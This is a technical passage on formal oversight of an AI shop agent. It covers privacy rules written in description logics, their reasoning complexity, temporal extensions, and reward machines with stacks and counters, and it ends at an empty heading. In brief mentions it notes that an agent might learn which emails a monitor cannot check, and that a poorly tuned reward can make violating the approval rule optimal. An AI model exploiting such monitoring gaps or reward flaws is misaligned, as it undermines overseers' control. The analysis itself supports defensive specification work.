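For example, ∃attaches.Invoice covers everything that has an invoice attached. An axiom C ⊑ D means that every C is a D. In a general axiom, both sides can be any description, of any length.

Subsumption is the problem of deciding whether one concept falls under another. Given some axioms, A falls under B if every A is a B in every possible world where the axioms hold. If a type of email falls under Leak, every email of that type violates Privacy.

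Suppose the agent sends the courier a return notice whenever a customer sends something back, with the refund form attached. The overseer has these axioms:

| No. | Axiom | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefundForm ⊑ ∃lists.CardNumber | Every refund form lists a card number |
| 2 | CardNumber ⊑ PaymentDetail | Card numbers are payment details |
| 3 | ∃lists.PaymentDetail ⊑ Sensitive | Whatever lists a payment detail is sensitive |
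| 4 | Courier ⊑ Outsider | Couriers are outsiders |
| 5 | ReturnNotice ⊑ ∃attaches.RefundForm | Return notices have a refund form attached |
| 6 | ReturnNotice ⊑ ∃sentTo.Courier | Return notices go to a courier |
| 7 | ∃attaches.Sensitive ⊑ Revealing | Whatever attaches something sensitive is revealing |
| 8 | ∃sentTo.Outsider ⊑ External | Whatever goes to an outsider is external |
| 9 | Revealing ⊓ External ⊑ Leak | Whatever is both revealing and external is a leak |

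An overseer would more naturally write the last three as one axiom, ∃attaches.Sensitive ⊓ ∃sentTo.Outsider ⊑ Leak. The helper names Revealing and External are there because the standard procedure accepts only short axioms. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) shows that a program can break any set of EL axioms into short ones in linear time.

Their procedure keeps a growing list of conclusions and applies an axiom whenever earlier conclusions match its left side:

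| Step | Conclusion | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CardNumber falls under PaymentDetail | axiom 2 |
| 2 | RefundForm lists some CardNumber | axiom 1 |
| 3 | RefundForm falls under Sensitive | steps 1 and 2, axiom 3 |
| 4 | Courier falls under Outsider | axiom 4 |
| 5 | ReturnNotice attaches some RefundForm | axiom 5 |
| 6 | ReturnNotice goes to some Courier | axiom 6 |
| 7 | ReturnNotice falls under Revealing | steps 3 and 5, axiom 7 |
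| 8 | ReturnNotice falls under External | steps 4 and 6, axiom 8 |
| 9 | ReturnNotice falls under Leak | steps 7 and 8, axiom 9 |

So every return notice is a leak, even though no single axiom mentions both. The overseer can find this out before the agent sends a notice.

The procedure is fast because it never withdraws a conclusion or adds a new name. Ten concept names and three relations allow about 100 conclusions of the form "X falls under Y" and 300 of the form "X has relation r to some Y", so it must stop after drawing at most about 400 conclusions. If it stops without placing ReturnNotice under Leak, the finished list describes a possible world in which all the axioms hold and some return notice is not a leak, as Baader and colleagues prove. Deleting axiom 4 leads to this result, since no other axiom makes a courier an outsider.

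Subsumption in EL with general axioms is therefore in P. It is also P-complete, and *Generalized Complexity of ALC Subsumption* (Meier, 2012) shows that "and" alone is enough to make it P-complete. The method works on very large sets of definitions. Meier's example is the clinical terminology SNOMED CT, which uses a language of this family and has about 400,000 axioms.

### Adding "not", "or" and "all"

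ALC is the usual next step up. It has everything in EL and three further kinds of description:

| Description | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ¬C | whatever is not a C |
| C ⊔ D | whatever is a C, a D or both |
| ∀r.C | whatever has the relation r only to Cs |

∀sentTo.Staff includes even an email with no recipients, because such an email has no recipient who isn't staff.

With general axioms, subsumption in ALC is EXPTIME-complete. The complexity depends on the kind of axioms as well as the operators. *A Parameterized Complexity View on Description Logic Reasoning* (de Haan, 2018) restates the result that checking whether an ALC concept can have any instances is only PSPACE-complete if the axioms are acyclic definitions, where each name has at most one definition and no definition leads back to itself. According to Haase and Lutz (2008), most ontologies (sets of concept definitions) in practical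 use don't need general axioms, and SNOMED CT is acyclic. But adding a single general axiom to acyclic definitions is enough to make the problem EXPTIME-complete again. De Haan's proof defines a name A as "whatever obeys all the general axioms", which ALC can express with "not" and "or", and then adds the single axiom ⊤ ⊑ A.

Brachman and Levesque (2005) name case analysis as a major reason such reasoning takes so much computation. Suppose every contact is either staff or an outsider, and the shop must log sensitive emails to either kind. Then the shop must log every sensitive email to a contact, even if nobody knows which kind the contact is. To reach that conclusion, a program has to try each case in turn. Thirty independent either-or facts can produce more than a billion combinations.

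Adding inverse relations to EL also makes reasoning much harder, even without "or". The resulting logic, ELI, lets a definition follow a relation backwards. For example, ∃attaches⁻.LegalEmail ⊑ Privileged makes a record privileged if it is attached to an email from the lawyers. This axiom is equivalent to LegalEmail ⊑ ∀attaches.Privileged, so inverse relations introduce a form of "all". A refund form attached to a lawyer's email now has properties that other refund forms lack, so a program can no longer keep one list per name. Baader's textbook procedure for ELI keeps lists for sets of names, of which there can be exponentially many. Baader and colleagues had shown only that reasoning in ELI is PSPACE-hard in 2005. Baader, Brandt and Lutz then proved in *Pushing the EL Envelope Further* that it is EXPTIME-complete.

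With general axioms the results look like this:

| Language | Subsumption |
|---|---|
| "and" alone | P-complete |
| EL | P-complete |
| EL with disjoint concepts and transitive relations | polynomial |
| EL with "or" | EXPTIME-complete |
| EL with "not" before names | EXPTIME-complete |
| EL with "at least two", as in "at least two attachments" | EXPTIME-complete |
| "and" with ∀r.C, without ∃r.C | EXPTIME-complete |
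| ELI | EXPTIME-complete |
| ALC | EXPTIME-complete |

### A proven exponential, and what softens it

Reasoning in ALC and ELI with general axioms is EXPTIME-complete, and P and EXPTIME provably differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. Bednarczyk (2019), in *Statistical EL is ExpTime-complete*, calls a probabilistic version of EL "provably intractable" for the same reason. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, so ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm for it depends on the unproven conjecture that P and PSPACE differ.

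However, the theorem concerns only the worst case. Klinov and Parsia (2013), in *Consequence-based Reasoning for Lightweight Description Logics*, report that in 2009 Yevgeny Kazakov's program worked out the whole hierarchy of GALEN, a large medical ontology, in a few seconds. The full version of GALEN uses inverse relations, so it falls outside EL.

An overseer may also care more about the number of records than the number of definitions, since a shop might have fifty definitions and a million customers. Data complexity measures how the computation grows with the number of records while the definitions stay fixed. By this measure, deciding whether a record falls under a concept takes polynomial time in EL and ELI. A program for ELI can keep a set of concepts for each record and add to it as the relations between records require. With *k* concept names and *n* records, it makes at most *k*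 × *n* additions, and the exponential part of the work depends only on the definitions. In ALC the same problem is coNP-complete, because the program may have to consider separate cases for every record whose status is open. Ullrich Hustadt, Boris Motik and Ulrike Sattler showed this in 2005 for a larger family of logics.

Polynomial data complexity doesn't guarantee a practical running time. De Haan points out that a running time of *n*ᵏ is polynomial for each fixed *k* but impractical for *n* = 100 and *k* = 10, where it comes to 10²⁰ steps, or more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. A running time of 2ᵏ × *n* would need about 100,000 steps for the same values. The method for ELI is of the second kind, because the exponent of *n* doesn't depend on the size of the definitions.

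### Privacy rules that EL cannot express

Some natural refinements of Privacy do not fit into EL:

- *Exceptions.* "A courier is an outsider unless it has signed a confidentiality agreement" needs "not", as in Courier ⊓ ¬∃signed.Agreement ⊑ Outsider.
- *"Only".* "An email is internal if it goes only to staff" needs ∀sentTo.Staff. EL can express that an email goes to some member of staff, but an email to a colleague and a journalist satisfies that too.
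- *Either-or conclusions.* "Every contact is staff or an outsider" needs "or" on the right side of an axiom.

An "or" on the left side of an axiom doesn't make reasoning harder. For example, "A record is sensitive if it lists a payment detail or a medical note" can be written as two EL axioms, one for each case.

Plain EL also cannot express that nobody is both staff and an outsider. Bednarczyk notes that every set of EL axioms is consistent, so reasoning in EL cannot detect that two definitions clash. Baader and colleagues show that adding a symbol for the empty concept, ⊥, makes this possible and keeps subsumption polynomial. The axiom Staff ⊓ Outsider ⊑ ⊥ then makes the two concepts disjoint. An overseer can also use numeric conditions such as "over 100 euros" without making reasoning much harder, but adding "100 euros or less" makes the problem EXPTIME-hard, because every amount satisfies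 one of the two conditions and together they act as an "or".

### An unrecorded fact is unknown

Description logics make the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the records may be true or false. Databases usually make the closed-world assumption, under which it is false. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) illustrates the difference with a table that lists two computer science courses. A database reports that there are two. The listed facts alone don't imply this, because the table might omit a course or list the same course under two codes.

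This affects the exception about couriers. Suppose the shop has no record of an agreement with a courier called Swift. In ALC, the rule does not make Swift an outsider, because Swift may have signed an agreement that nobody recorded, and the axiom applies only to couriers that provably have not signed. So accepting the extra computation that "not" requires does not by itself give the overseer the exception as most people would understand it, where a courier with no recorded agreement is an outsider.

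"Only" has the same problem. Records showing that an email went to two members of staff don't prove that it went only to staff, since there could be a third recipient. The closed-world assumption is more sensible for the mail server, which has the complete list of recipients, than for the customer database, which probably has many gaps. An overseer therefore has to decide separately for each source of facts whether to treat anything missing from it as false.

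### Is a restricted language worth having?

Levesque and Brachman made the classic argument for restricting a language. A program that reasons about concepts usually serves a larger system, such as a robot that must check whether it is raining before it goes out. If the language is full first-order logic, no algorithm can answer every query, however fast the hardware. The program can stop after a time limit and return "unknown", but then the system's conclusions depend on the quirks of the program rather than on the meaning of the definitions. In their words, "we can guarantee getting an answer, but not the one we wanted". They also thought good average performance was not enough, because nobody could say what an average query looks like. They therefore argued for limiting what people can write. They thought the loss would often be bearable, because much of the power of first-order logic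 comes from letting people leave details unsaid, such as which of two men is Sue's father.

Adding one operator to a language can make subsumption intractable. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) compares two small languages that differ only in an operator that narrows a relation to some of the things it leads to. With the operator, one can write "every recipient who is an outsider is an approved partner", and without it only "every recipient is an approved partner". Subsumption takes quadratic time without the operator and is coNP-complete with it, even when there are no background axioms. Brachman and Levesque called this a "computational cliff". Such cliffs are hard to predict by intuition. Nebel (1988) proved that complete reasoning is intractable for KANDOR, a deliberately restricted system reputed to be both complete and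 fast.

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that the restricted languages of the time were too weak for the general use their designers intended. They listed ordinary concepts that those languages could not define, such as an unemployed person (a person who is *not* employed) and someone who may legally work in the United States (who is of working age and a citizen *or* a legal immigrant). Users have to enter such a concept as an undefined name, and because the program cannot work out what falls under it, someone has to state each case by hand. When researchers rewrote a medical diagnosis system in one of these languages, the program could classify fewer than a third of its concepts, partly for this reason. Different teams also invented incompatible workarounds. Doyle and Patil preferred an expressive language with a program that users can interrupt,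 and argued that the program's value depends on how useful its answers are overall rather than on its slowest case.

They also suggested allowing a limited number of short either-or statements instead of none. This compromise fails for EL with general axioms. Baader and colleagues show that one axiom of the form A ⊑ B ⊔ C is enough to make subsumption EXPTIME-complete, because it can apply to any number of things.

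For Privacy, which side has the better argument depends on what happens when the program has no answer. Suppose the program checks each email before the agent sends it. Under a blocklist, the email goes out unless the program proves that it is a leak. A program that misses conclusions or runs out of time then lets leaks through, and an agent might learn which emails are too complicated to check. Levesque and Brachman's demand for complete answers in predictable time seems right here, and EL meets it. Under an allowlist, the email goes out only if the program proves that it is permitted. A missing answer then delays a legitimate email but leaks nothing, so an expressive language with a time limit is acceptable.

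The customer's accountant is a harder test. The accountant should be able to receive that customer's invoices but nobody else's. To express this, a definition has to compare the recipient of the email with the accountant of the customer the invoice is about. Neither EL nor ALC can compare two chains of relations in this way, and Baader and colleagues note that adding such comparisons freely makes even EL undecidable. But their polynomial-time extension of EL does allow one chain to imply a relation:

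about ∘ accountant ⊑ mayReceive

This means that a customer's accountant may receive any record about that customer. A few lines of ordinary code can then check every pair of attachment and recipient in an email and block the email if any pair is missing from *mayReceive*. The same method handles the couriers, with a positive rule that a courier with a signed agreement may receive delivery details.

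Writing Privacy as a list of permissions therefore recovers much of what EL seemed to lose. Doyle and Patil's complaint still has some force, because part of the rule is now in code outside the logic, where the subsumption procedure cannot check it.

Little evidence exists so far on how much such definitions help with current AI agents. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, used industry ontologies to set which actions an agent may take and to generate test scenarios for it. Their scenarios covered 48.3% of regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented user personas. The advantage over simply prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study did not test the definitions as input to a subsumption procedure, so it has little bearing on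 the choice between EL and ALC.

### Concepts that change over time

The definitions so far describe a single moment, while G ¬leak is about a whole run. In 2008 Franz Baader, Silvio Ghilardi and Carsten Lutz combined ALC and LTL in a logic called ALC-LTL. Its formulas are LTL formulas with ALC statements in place of atomic propositions. The privacy rule becomes G(Leak ⊑ ⊥), meaning the concept Leak is empty at every moment. Definitions can also change during a run, as in "couriers are outsiders until the new contract takes effect".

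The cost depends on which names keep their meaning. A concept is rigid if its instances never change. CardNumber is plausibly rigid, whereas Courier is not, since people change jobs. A relation can be rigid too, and *about* is an example, because a record about one customer does not later become a record about another. Baader, Ghilardi and Lutz found these costs for checking whether a formula is consistent:

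| Rigid names | Consistency in ALC-LTL |
|---|---|
| none | EXPTIME-complete |
| concepts only | NEXPTIME-complete |
| relations | 2EXPTIME-complete |

NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP. Each "yes" answer to a NEXPTIME problem has evidence that may be exponentially long and that a program can check in exponential time.

Without rigid names, adding time to ALC does not raise the complexity class. A program can work out which ALC statements must hold together at some moment and check each such set separately. Rigid concepts link the moments, because a card number on Monday must still be one on Friday, so the program has to guess one set of possible things that works for every moment. Rigid relations also require the connections between things to match across moments. The program may then have to combine exponentially many moments into one ALC problem, which takes time exponential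 in its size to solve.

ALC-LTL does not allow temporal operators inside a concept, so it cannot define a former courier as someone who was a courier at some earlier time. Logics that allow such operators inside concepts are typically undecidable if they also have rigid relations.

An overseer can often avoid rigid relations by naming the records. For example, the formula G(about(record12, customer7) → G about(record12, customer7)) makes the connection between that record and that customer permanent once it holds, and it requires only the EXPTIME version of the logic. The overseer needs a separate formula for each connection. This method also does not cover things that the axioms imply but nobody has named, such as the card number that every refund form must list.

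## What can a reward machine express, and what can be checked about it?

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, needs numerical rewards, but LTL formulas and description-logic axioms are only true or false. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads which propositions are true at each moment and outputs a reward, so the reward for an action can depend on what happened before it.

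### The approval rule as a machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine by these parts:

- a finite set U of states, including a start state u₀
- a finite set F of terminal states, in which the run ends (F can be empty)
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes a state and the set of true propositions and returns the next state
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same input and returns a number.

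Here the labelling function L takes a whole step (s, a, s′) as input, where s is the environment's state before the action, a is the action, and s′ is the state after it.

A machine for Approval needs the states *unapproved*, where it starts, and *approved*, and a terminal state *breach*:

| State | True propositions | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| unapproved | approval | approved | 0 |
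| unapproved | refund without approval | breach | −10 |
| unapproved | neither | unapproved | 0 |
| approved | refund | approved | +1 |
| approved | no refund | approved | 0 |

On the run with the broken kettle, it does this:

| Moment | True propositions | State before | Reward | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | complaint | unapproved | 0 | unapproved |
| 1 | none | unapproved | 0 | unapproved |
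| 2 | approval | unapproved | 0 | approved |
| 3 | refund | approved | +1 | approved |
| 4 | answer | approved | 0 | approved |

Without the approval at moment 2, the same refund at moment 3 would have earned −10 and ended the run.

Definitions of reward machines vary slightly. In *RM-VLM* (2026), which generates reward machines from task descriptions in English, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the reward depends only on the machine's states before and after the step. A refund and an answer in *approved* would then earn the same reward, because neither changes the machine's state. To reward them differently, the overseer would have to add a state for "refund just issued".

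### Showing the agent the machine's state

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that each reward depends only on the latest step. The rewards for Approval are not Markovian if the shop's current state doesn't show whether a supervisor has approved a refund.

The remedy is to let the agent see the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state. If the environment moves from s to s′ after action a, the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The new pair (s′, u′) therefore has the same probability as s′ had alone, and the reward depends only on the old pair and the latest step. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in this enlarged environment as in the original task, where the return is the sum of all rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. Ordinary algorithms then apply,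 but the environment is larger. For example, 10,000 shop states and two working machine states make 20,000 pairs.

Because the learning algorithm has access to the reward machine, it can use one experience to learn about several states. When the agent issues an unapproved refund, the algorithm can work out that the same refund would have earned +1 in *approved*, and update its estimates for both states. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) found that this method learned much faster than standard Q-learning in all three test environments.

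Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards that leave the best policies unchanged, sped up learning further in two of the three. However, shaping can make a machine misleading to read. In one example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. After automatic shaping, stepping on a decoration earns 0.9 or 1, and delivering the coffee earns 2. The best policy still avoids the decorations, but an overseer who inspected the shaped machine would find a reward for the forbidden act. It seems better to inspect the unshaped machine.

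### Quota and the limit of finite memory

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, the reward can also depend on history, but only on whether that history belongs to particular regular languages, which are sets of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting how often something has happened as an example of what a reward machine cannot express.

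Quota, the rule that refunds never outnumber approvals, requires such a count. If the overseer caps the number of unused approvals at *k*, a machine can have one state for each number from 0 to *k*, plus *breach*. An approval moves the machine up one state, or leaves it at *k* if it is already there. A refund moves it down one state, or from 0 to *breach*.

No machine with fewer than *k* + 1 working states can do this. For any whole numbers 0 ≤ *i* < *j* ≤ *k*, Quota allows *j* refunds after *j* approvals, but after only *i* approvals, the same *j* refunds include a breach. The machine has to output different rewards in the two cases, so it must be in different states after *i* approvals and after *j*.

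Without a cap, no finite machine is large enough. Suppose a machine has 100 working states and receives 100 approvals, one per moment. Counting the start, it has been in a working state 101 times, so it must have been in the same state twice, say after 30 approvals and after 70. From that state it outputs the same rewards for the same inputs. But 70 refunds are fine after 70 approvals and a breach after 30, so the machine is wrong in one of the two cases. This is a pumping argument because the 40 approvals in between form a loop, which we can remove or repeat without changing the machine's final state.

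The cap changes the rule slightly. If a supervisor approves 11 refunds in a row under a cap of 10, the machine treats the 11th refund as a breach. A higher cap is easy to write in English, but the machine needs more states to count that high, and a cap of a million needs a million and one states.

The counting can also be done outside the machine. The machines in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) test conditions on the environment's state directly instead of reading propositions. If the payment system keeps a balance of unused approvals, such a machine can enforce Quota with a single working state by testing whether the balance is zero. The overseer then has to trust that the payment system calculates the balance correctly.

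### Translating other languages into reward machines

Few people would want to write a machine with hundreds of states by hand. Camacho and colleagues propose translating other languages into reward machines, so that one learning algorithm can work for all of them. The overseer can write rules in LTLf, pure-past LTL, the safety or co-safety part of LTL, regular expressions, or parts of the planning language Golog, and attach a reward to each rule. A program translates each rule into a deterministic finite-state machine that accepts the histories satisfying it. It then runs these machines side by side as one reward machine, which at each moment gives the total reward for all the rules the history satisfies.

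The agent therefore receives the reward again at every moment that a rule stays true. The formula for the coffee task needs an extra clause to stop the agent from collecting its reward twice.

Running machines side by side multiplies their sizes, so ten rules with four states each can produce a machine with more than a million states. A single rule can also grow enormously in translation. Suppose every moment of a log mentions one order number, which the propositions d₁ to dₙ spell out in binary, and *last* is true only at the final moment. In LTLf, the rule "the last order number has appeared before" is

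F(¬last ∧ (d₁ ↔ F(last ∧ d₁)) ∧ … ∧ (dₙ ↔ F(last ∧ dₙ))).

The length of this formula is proportional to *n*. Any number could come last, so a deterministic machine has to keep track of the set of numbers that have appeared. There are 2ⁿ possible numbers and 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, and each set needs its own state. For *n* = 10, a formula of about 70 symbols requires a machine with at least 2¹⁰²⁴ states.

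Camacho and colleagues give a doubly exponential bound for translating the main temporal logics on their list, and add that existing translation programs work well in practice. The bound is looser than necessary for pure-past formulas, where the growth is only exponential.

### Reward machines and LTL compared

On finite runs, reward machines can express everything LTLf can, and more. A machine with two states can express the rule requiring an audit entry at every second moment, which Wolper proved LTL cannot express. A reward machine can also grade behaviour, for example by giving a reward of 3 for an answer within a day and 1 for a later one.

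On runs that never end, LTL can express properties that reward machines can't, such as Reply. Suppose that, for some machine and threshold *c*, runs satisfying Reply earned at least *c* and all others earned less. Consider a run in which one complaint never gets an answer. For any *H*, some compliant run matches it for the first *H* moments and then answers everything. If γ is below 1, the contribution of rewards after moment *H* shrinks toward zero as *H* grows, so the returns of these compliant runs get arbitrarily close to the return of the violating run. Since the compliant runs all earn at least *c*, the violating run must too, which is a contradiction. Requiring compliant runs to earn strictly more than *c*, and all others at most *c*, fails by a similar argument, which starts from a compliant run and has the agent ignore a new complaint after moment *H*.

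The effect is large at ordinary discount factors. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at moment 1,000 adds only about 0.00004 to the return, so an agent has almost no incentive to give an answer that is already very late.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that reward machines and LTL can each express a ranking of policies that the other cannot. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls reward machines less expressive than LTL because they cannot state conditions on infinite sequences, but this leaves out what reward machines can express and LTL cannot, such as the audit rule.

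| Intention | LTL | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | yes | yes |
| Reply, no deadline | yes | no |
| Reply within *d* moments | yes | yes |
| Audit entry at every second moment | no | yes |
| More reward for faster answers | no | yes |
| Quota with a cap | yes | yes |
| Quota without a cap | no | no |

### Checking a finite machine

A program can check whether one rule implies another by running both machines on the same input and searching the pairs of states they can reach together. For example, Quota with a cap of 3 has five states, including *breach*, and Approval has three, so there are at most 15 pairs. No reachable pair has Approval breached and Quota intact, so Quota implies Approval. The search also finds the known counterexample to the converse, one approval followed by two refunds.

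The same search can determine whether two machines always give the same rewards. It takes polynomial time if the machines list their transitions one by one. If they describe transitions by formulas over many propositions, the program also has to solve a satisfiability problem for each pair of transitions.

An overseer with a finite model of the shop can also combine it with the reward machine, as in LTL model checking, and search the pairs of shop and machine states for a violation in polynomial time.

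A reward machine penalizes violations but does not forbid them, so whether a breach is possible may matter less than whether it earns the agent more reward. Suppose the overseer adds a reward of −1 for every moment the agent spends in *unapproved*, to encourage speed, and a supervisor typically takes 20 moments to decide. Waiting then loses about 20 in reward and an immediate unapproved refund loses 10, so the best policy is to break the rule. If the model includes probabilities, a program can compute the best policy in polynomial time and test whether it ever reaches *breach*. This check seems worth running before any training, because each number looks reasonable on its own.

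### Adding a stack

A pushdown reward machine also has a stack, a pile of symbols of which it can read and replace only the top one. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the stack extends what the machine can express from regular languages to deterministic context-free languages, the class that covers the syntax of many programming languages. Uncapped Quota now needs only one working state. Each approval adds a token to the stack, each refund removes one, and a refund with no token left is a breach. A stack can also enforce order, as in "undo the changes to a customer's account in the reverse order".

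The agent's learning problem becomes infinite if its policy can depend on the whole stack. Even a short run with four symbols and 20 additions has about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also trained agents that see only the top of the stack. In a task where the agent had to find treasure in a maze and retrace its path, these agents succeeded in all three mazes, the largest of which was 20 by 20, while agents that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the 5-by-5 maze. For Quota, an agent needs only the top symbol to comply, since it shows whether any approval is left.

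Scoring one log still takes little compute, because the machine updates its stack as it reads. Whether a breach can ever happen also remains decidable in polynomial time, even when the machine is combined with a finite model of the shop. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that no multitape Turing machine can solve the problem underlying this check, pushdown reachability, in time *N*^(2−ε) for any ε > 0.

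Comparing two stack-based rules is much harder. Deciding whether two deterministic pushdown machines accept the same runs was a famous open problem until Géraud Sénizergues showed in 1997 that an algorithm exists. *On long words avoiding Zimin patterns* (2019) reports an upper bound on its running time that is a tower of exponentials.

No algorithm can decide whether one such rule implies another. Leslie Valiant proved this in 1973 for an even simpler kind of machine, with a single counter that it can test for zero, as Prakash and Thejaswini (2022) recount in *On History-Deterministic One-Counter Nets*. A program with two counters, *x* and *y*, can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program halts. A log can list the program's steps. One machine can use its counter to check every entry about *x*, and another can check every entry about *y*. Some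 log passes both checks exactly when the program halts. The program therefore runs forever exactly when passing the first check implies failing the second, so an algorithm that could decide implication could also decide halting.

Overseers can avoid this in several ways:

- *Keep one of the two rules finite-state.* Checking whether uncapped Quota implies Approval is still feasible, because running a pushdown machine alongside a finite one requires only one stack.
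- *Use a counter that can only block.* Such a counter forbids a step when it is empty and has no other influence. The runs that Quota permits fit this pattern. Hofman and Totzke (2014), in *Trace Inclusion for One-Counter Nets Revisited*, show that implication between deterministic rules of this kind is in NL, so it takes only polynomial time. They prove that if a counterexample exists, there is one built from a few short stretches and at most two repeated loops. An overseer could therefore compare the shop's Quota with a regulator's version that allows five refunds on credit. "The shift ends only when no approvals are left" doesn't fit the pattern, because it requires a test for zero.
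- *Let the proposition fix the stack's move.* If an approval always adds a symbol and a refund always removes one, in every rule, the stacks rise and fall together and a program can treat them as one. *Beyond Language Equivalence on Visibly Pushdown Automata* (2009) gives the complexity of implication for such machines as EXPTIME-complete. That figure allows for machines that guess. Reward machines are deterministic, so for them the check takes polynomial time.

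### Adding counters

A counting reward automaton can have any number of counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) introduced these automata with the example of an agent that must observe the symbol A some number of times, then B, and then C as many times as it observed A. An automaton with one counter and two working states can reward this behavior. An automaton with two counters can simulate any computer program.

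A counting reward automaton can be built to simulate any given program and give a reward only if the program halts. No static check can therefore decide in general even whether such an automaton ever gives a reward, or whether a breach is possible.

Scoring one log still takes little compute if the automaton makes a fixed number of updates per moment. The definition also allows silent steps, in which the automaton updates its counters without reading anything, and an automaton that takes unlimited silent steps might never finish scoring a log. An overseer should therefore limit silent steps. The limit doesn't make the static checks decidable, because the log's length can again determine how many steps are available, as with the overseer's scripts.

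Silent steps can be a problem even when they end. Varricchione and colleagues ran counting automata on the maze task, where the counters had to encode the agent's whole path as a number. The number of operations per moment grew exponentially with the length of the path, and at best the agents learned to solve the smallest maze.

Bester and colleagues limit the length of a run, which also limits how high the counters can go. A machine with five states and two counters that rise by at most 1 per moment has about five million configurations in runs of at most 1,000 moments, and a program can search them all. The result covers only runs up to that length, and each further counter multiplies the number of configurations by about a thousand.

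These are the costs for deterministic machines:

| Memory beyond finite states | Can a breach happen? | Do two rules allow the same runs? | Does one rule imply the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| one counter that can only block | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| one counter with a zero test | polynomial | polynomial | undecidable |
| stack with moves fixed by the propositions | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
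| any single stack | polynomial | decidable, with a tower of exponentials as upper bound | undecidable |
| two or more counters with zero tests | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

For some newer languages, nobody has worked out which questions can be checked. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), for example, adds variables and memory to reward machines, which makes counting easy to write, but it does not establish which questions about the resulting machines are decidable.

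### Adding random rewards

A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution at each step, and the agent's reward is a number drawn at random from it. Corazza, Gavran and Neider designed it in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) for rewards such as the market price of ore, which varies for reasons the agent can't influence. In the shop, the reward for an answer might be the customer's rating.

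The machine still moves between its states deterministically, so it has no more memory than an ordinary reward machine and no check becomes undecidable. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines lead to the same best policy if their average rewards are always the same. A program can check this by searching pairs of states, as before, and comparing the average rewards.

A log of actual rewards is weaker evidence here. If an answer earns 4 on average and the log shows a 3, the overseer can only judge whether a 3 is plausible given the expected noise. Machines with equal averages can also differ in ways that matter to the overseer. A machine that always gives a reward of 1 counts as equivalent to one that gives 101 or −99 with equal probability, although the shop might be able to tolerate only one of them.

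## Can one objective language be both expressive and learnable?

An overseer who trains an agent by trial and error needs an objective that ranks good conduct above bad. The agent must also be able to learn good conduct from a limited number of attempts. These requirements often conflict, and for some objectives no fixed number of attempts is enough.

### Comparing languages by the rankings they produce

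A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. An objective ranks policies by giving each one a score. Subramani and colleagues use these rankings to compare 17 languages for objectives. One language covers another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The comparison uses whole rankings, not just the top policy, because training often fails to reach the best policy, so the objective also has to rank imperfect ones.

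They settled all 289 ordered pairs of languages. This is the part of their diagram that matters most here:

| Language | Score of a policy | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | expected discounted sum of rewards that depend only on the latest step | none of the others |
| Reward machines | the same, but a machine sets the rewards | Markov rewards |
| LTL | probability that the run satisfies the formula | none of the others |
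| Limit-average rewards | expected reward per moment in the long run | none of the others |
| Regularised rewards | expected discounted sum, plus or minus a term for how the policy randomises | Markov rewards |
| Outer nonlinear rewards | any function *f* of the expected discounted sum | Markov rewards |
| Functions of runs | expected value of any function of the run | Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards |
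| Functions of run distributions | any function of the probabilities of the possible runs | all of the above |

Among reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards, regularised rewards and outer nonlinear rewards, none can express every objective that another can. For example, an LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so in a deterministic environment it can split deterministic policies into two groups but cannot put three of them in strict order. Limit-average rewards don't depend on any finite part of the run, so they cannot favour an agent that greets the customer at the start.

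The broadest languages are more useful in proofs than in training. For example, Subramani and colleagues show that applying a function *f* to the discounted sum of each run's rewards, and then averaging, covers all functions of runs. Suppose there are nine kinds of step, with rewards 0 to 8, and the discount factor is 0.1. Each digit of a sum such as 3.0718… then identifies one step, so the sum identifies the whole run and *f* can assign that run any value. But *f* needs the sum to unlimited precision, which no computer can provide. Functions of several expected sums can match functions of run distributions, but they may need a separate reward for every possible transition. A shop with 10,000 states and five actions could have 500 million transitions.

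The comparison is limited to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to stationary policies, whose choices depend only on the current state. A stationary agent can't remember an approval unless the current state records it, so the comparison leaves out some situations where reward machines are most useful. The results showing that one language does not cover another also hold for policies with memory, but some of the positive results do not.

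### Speed and accuracy

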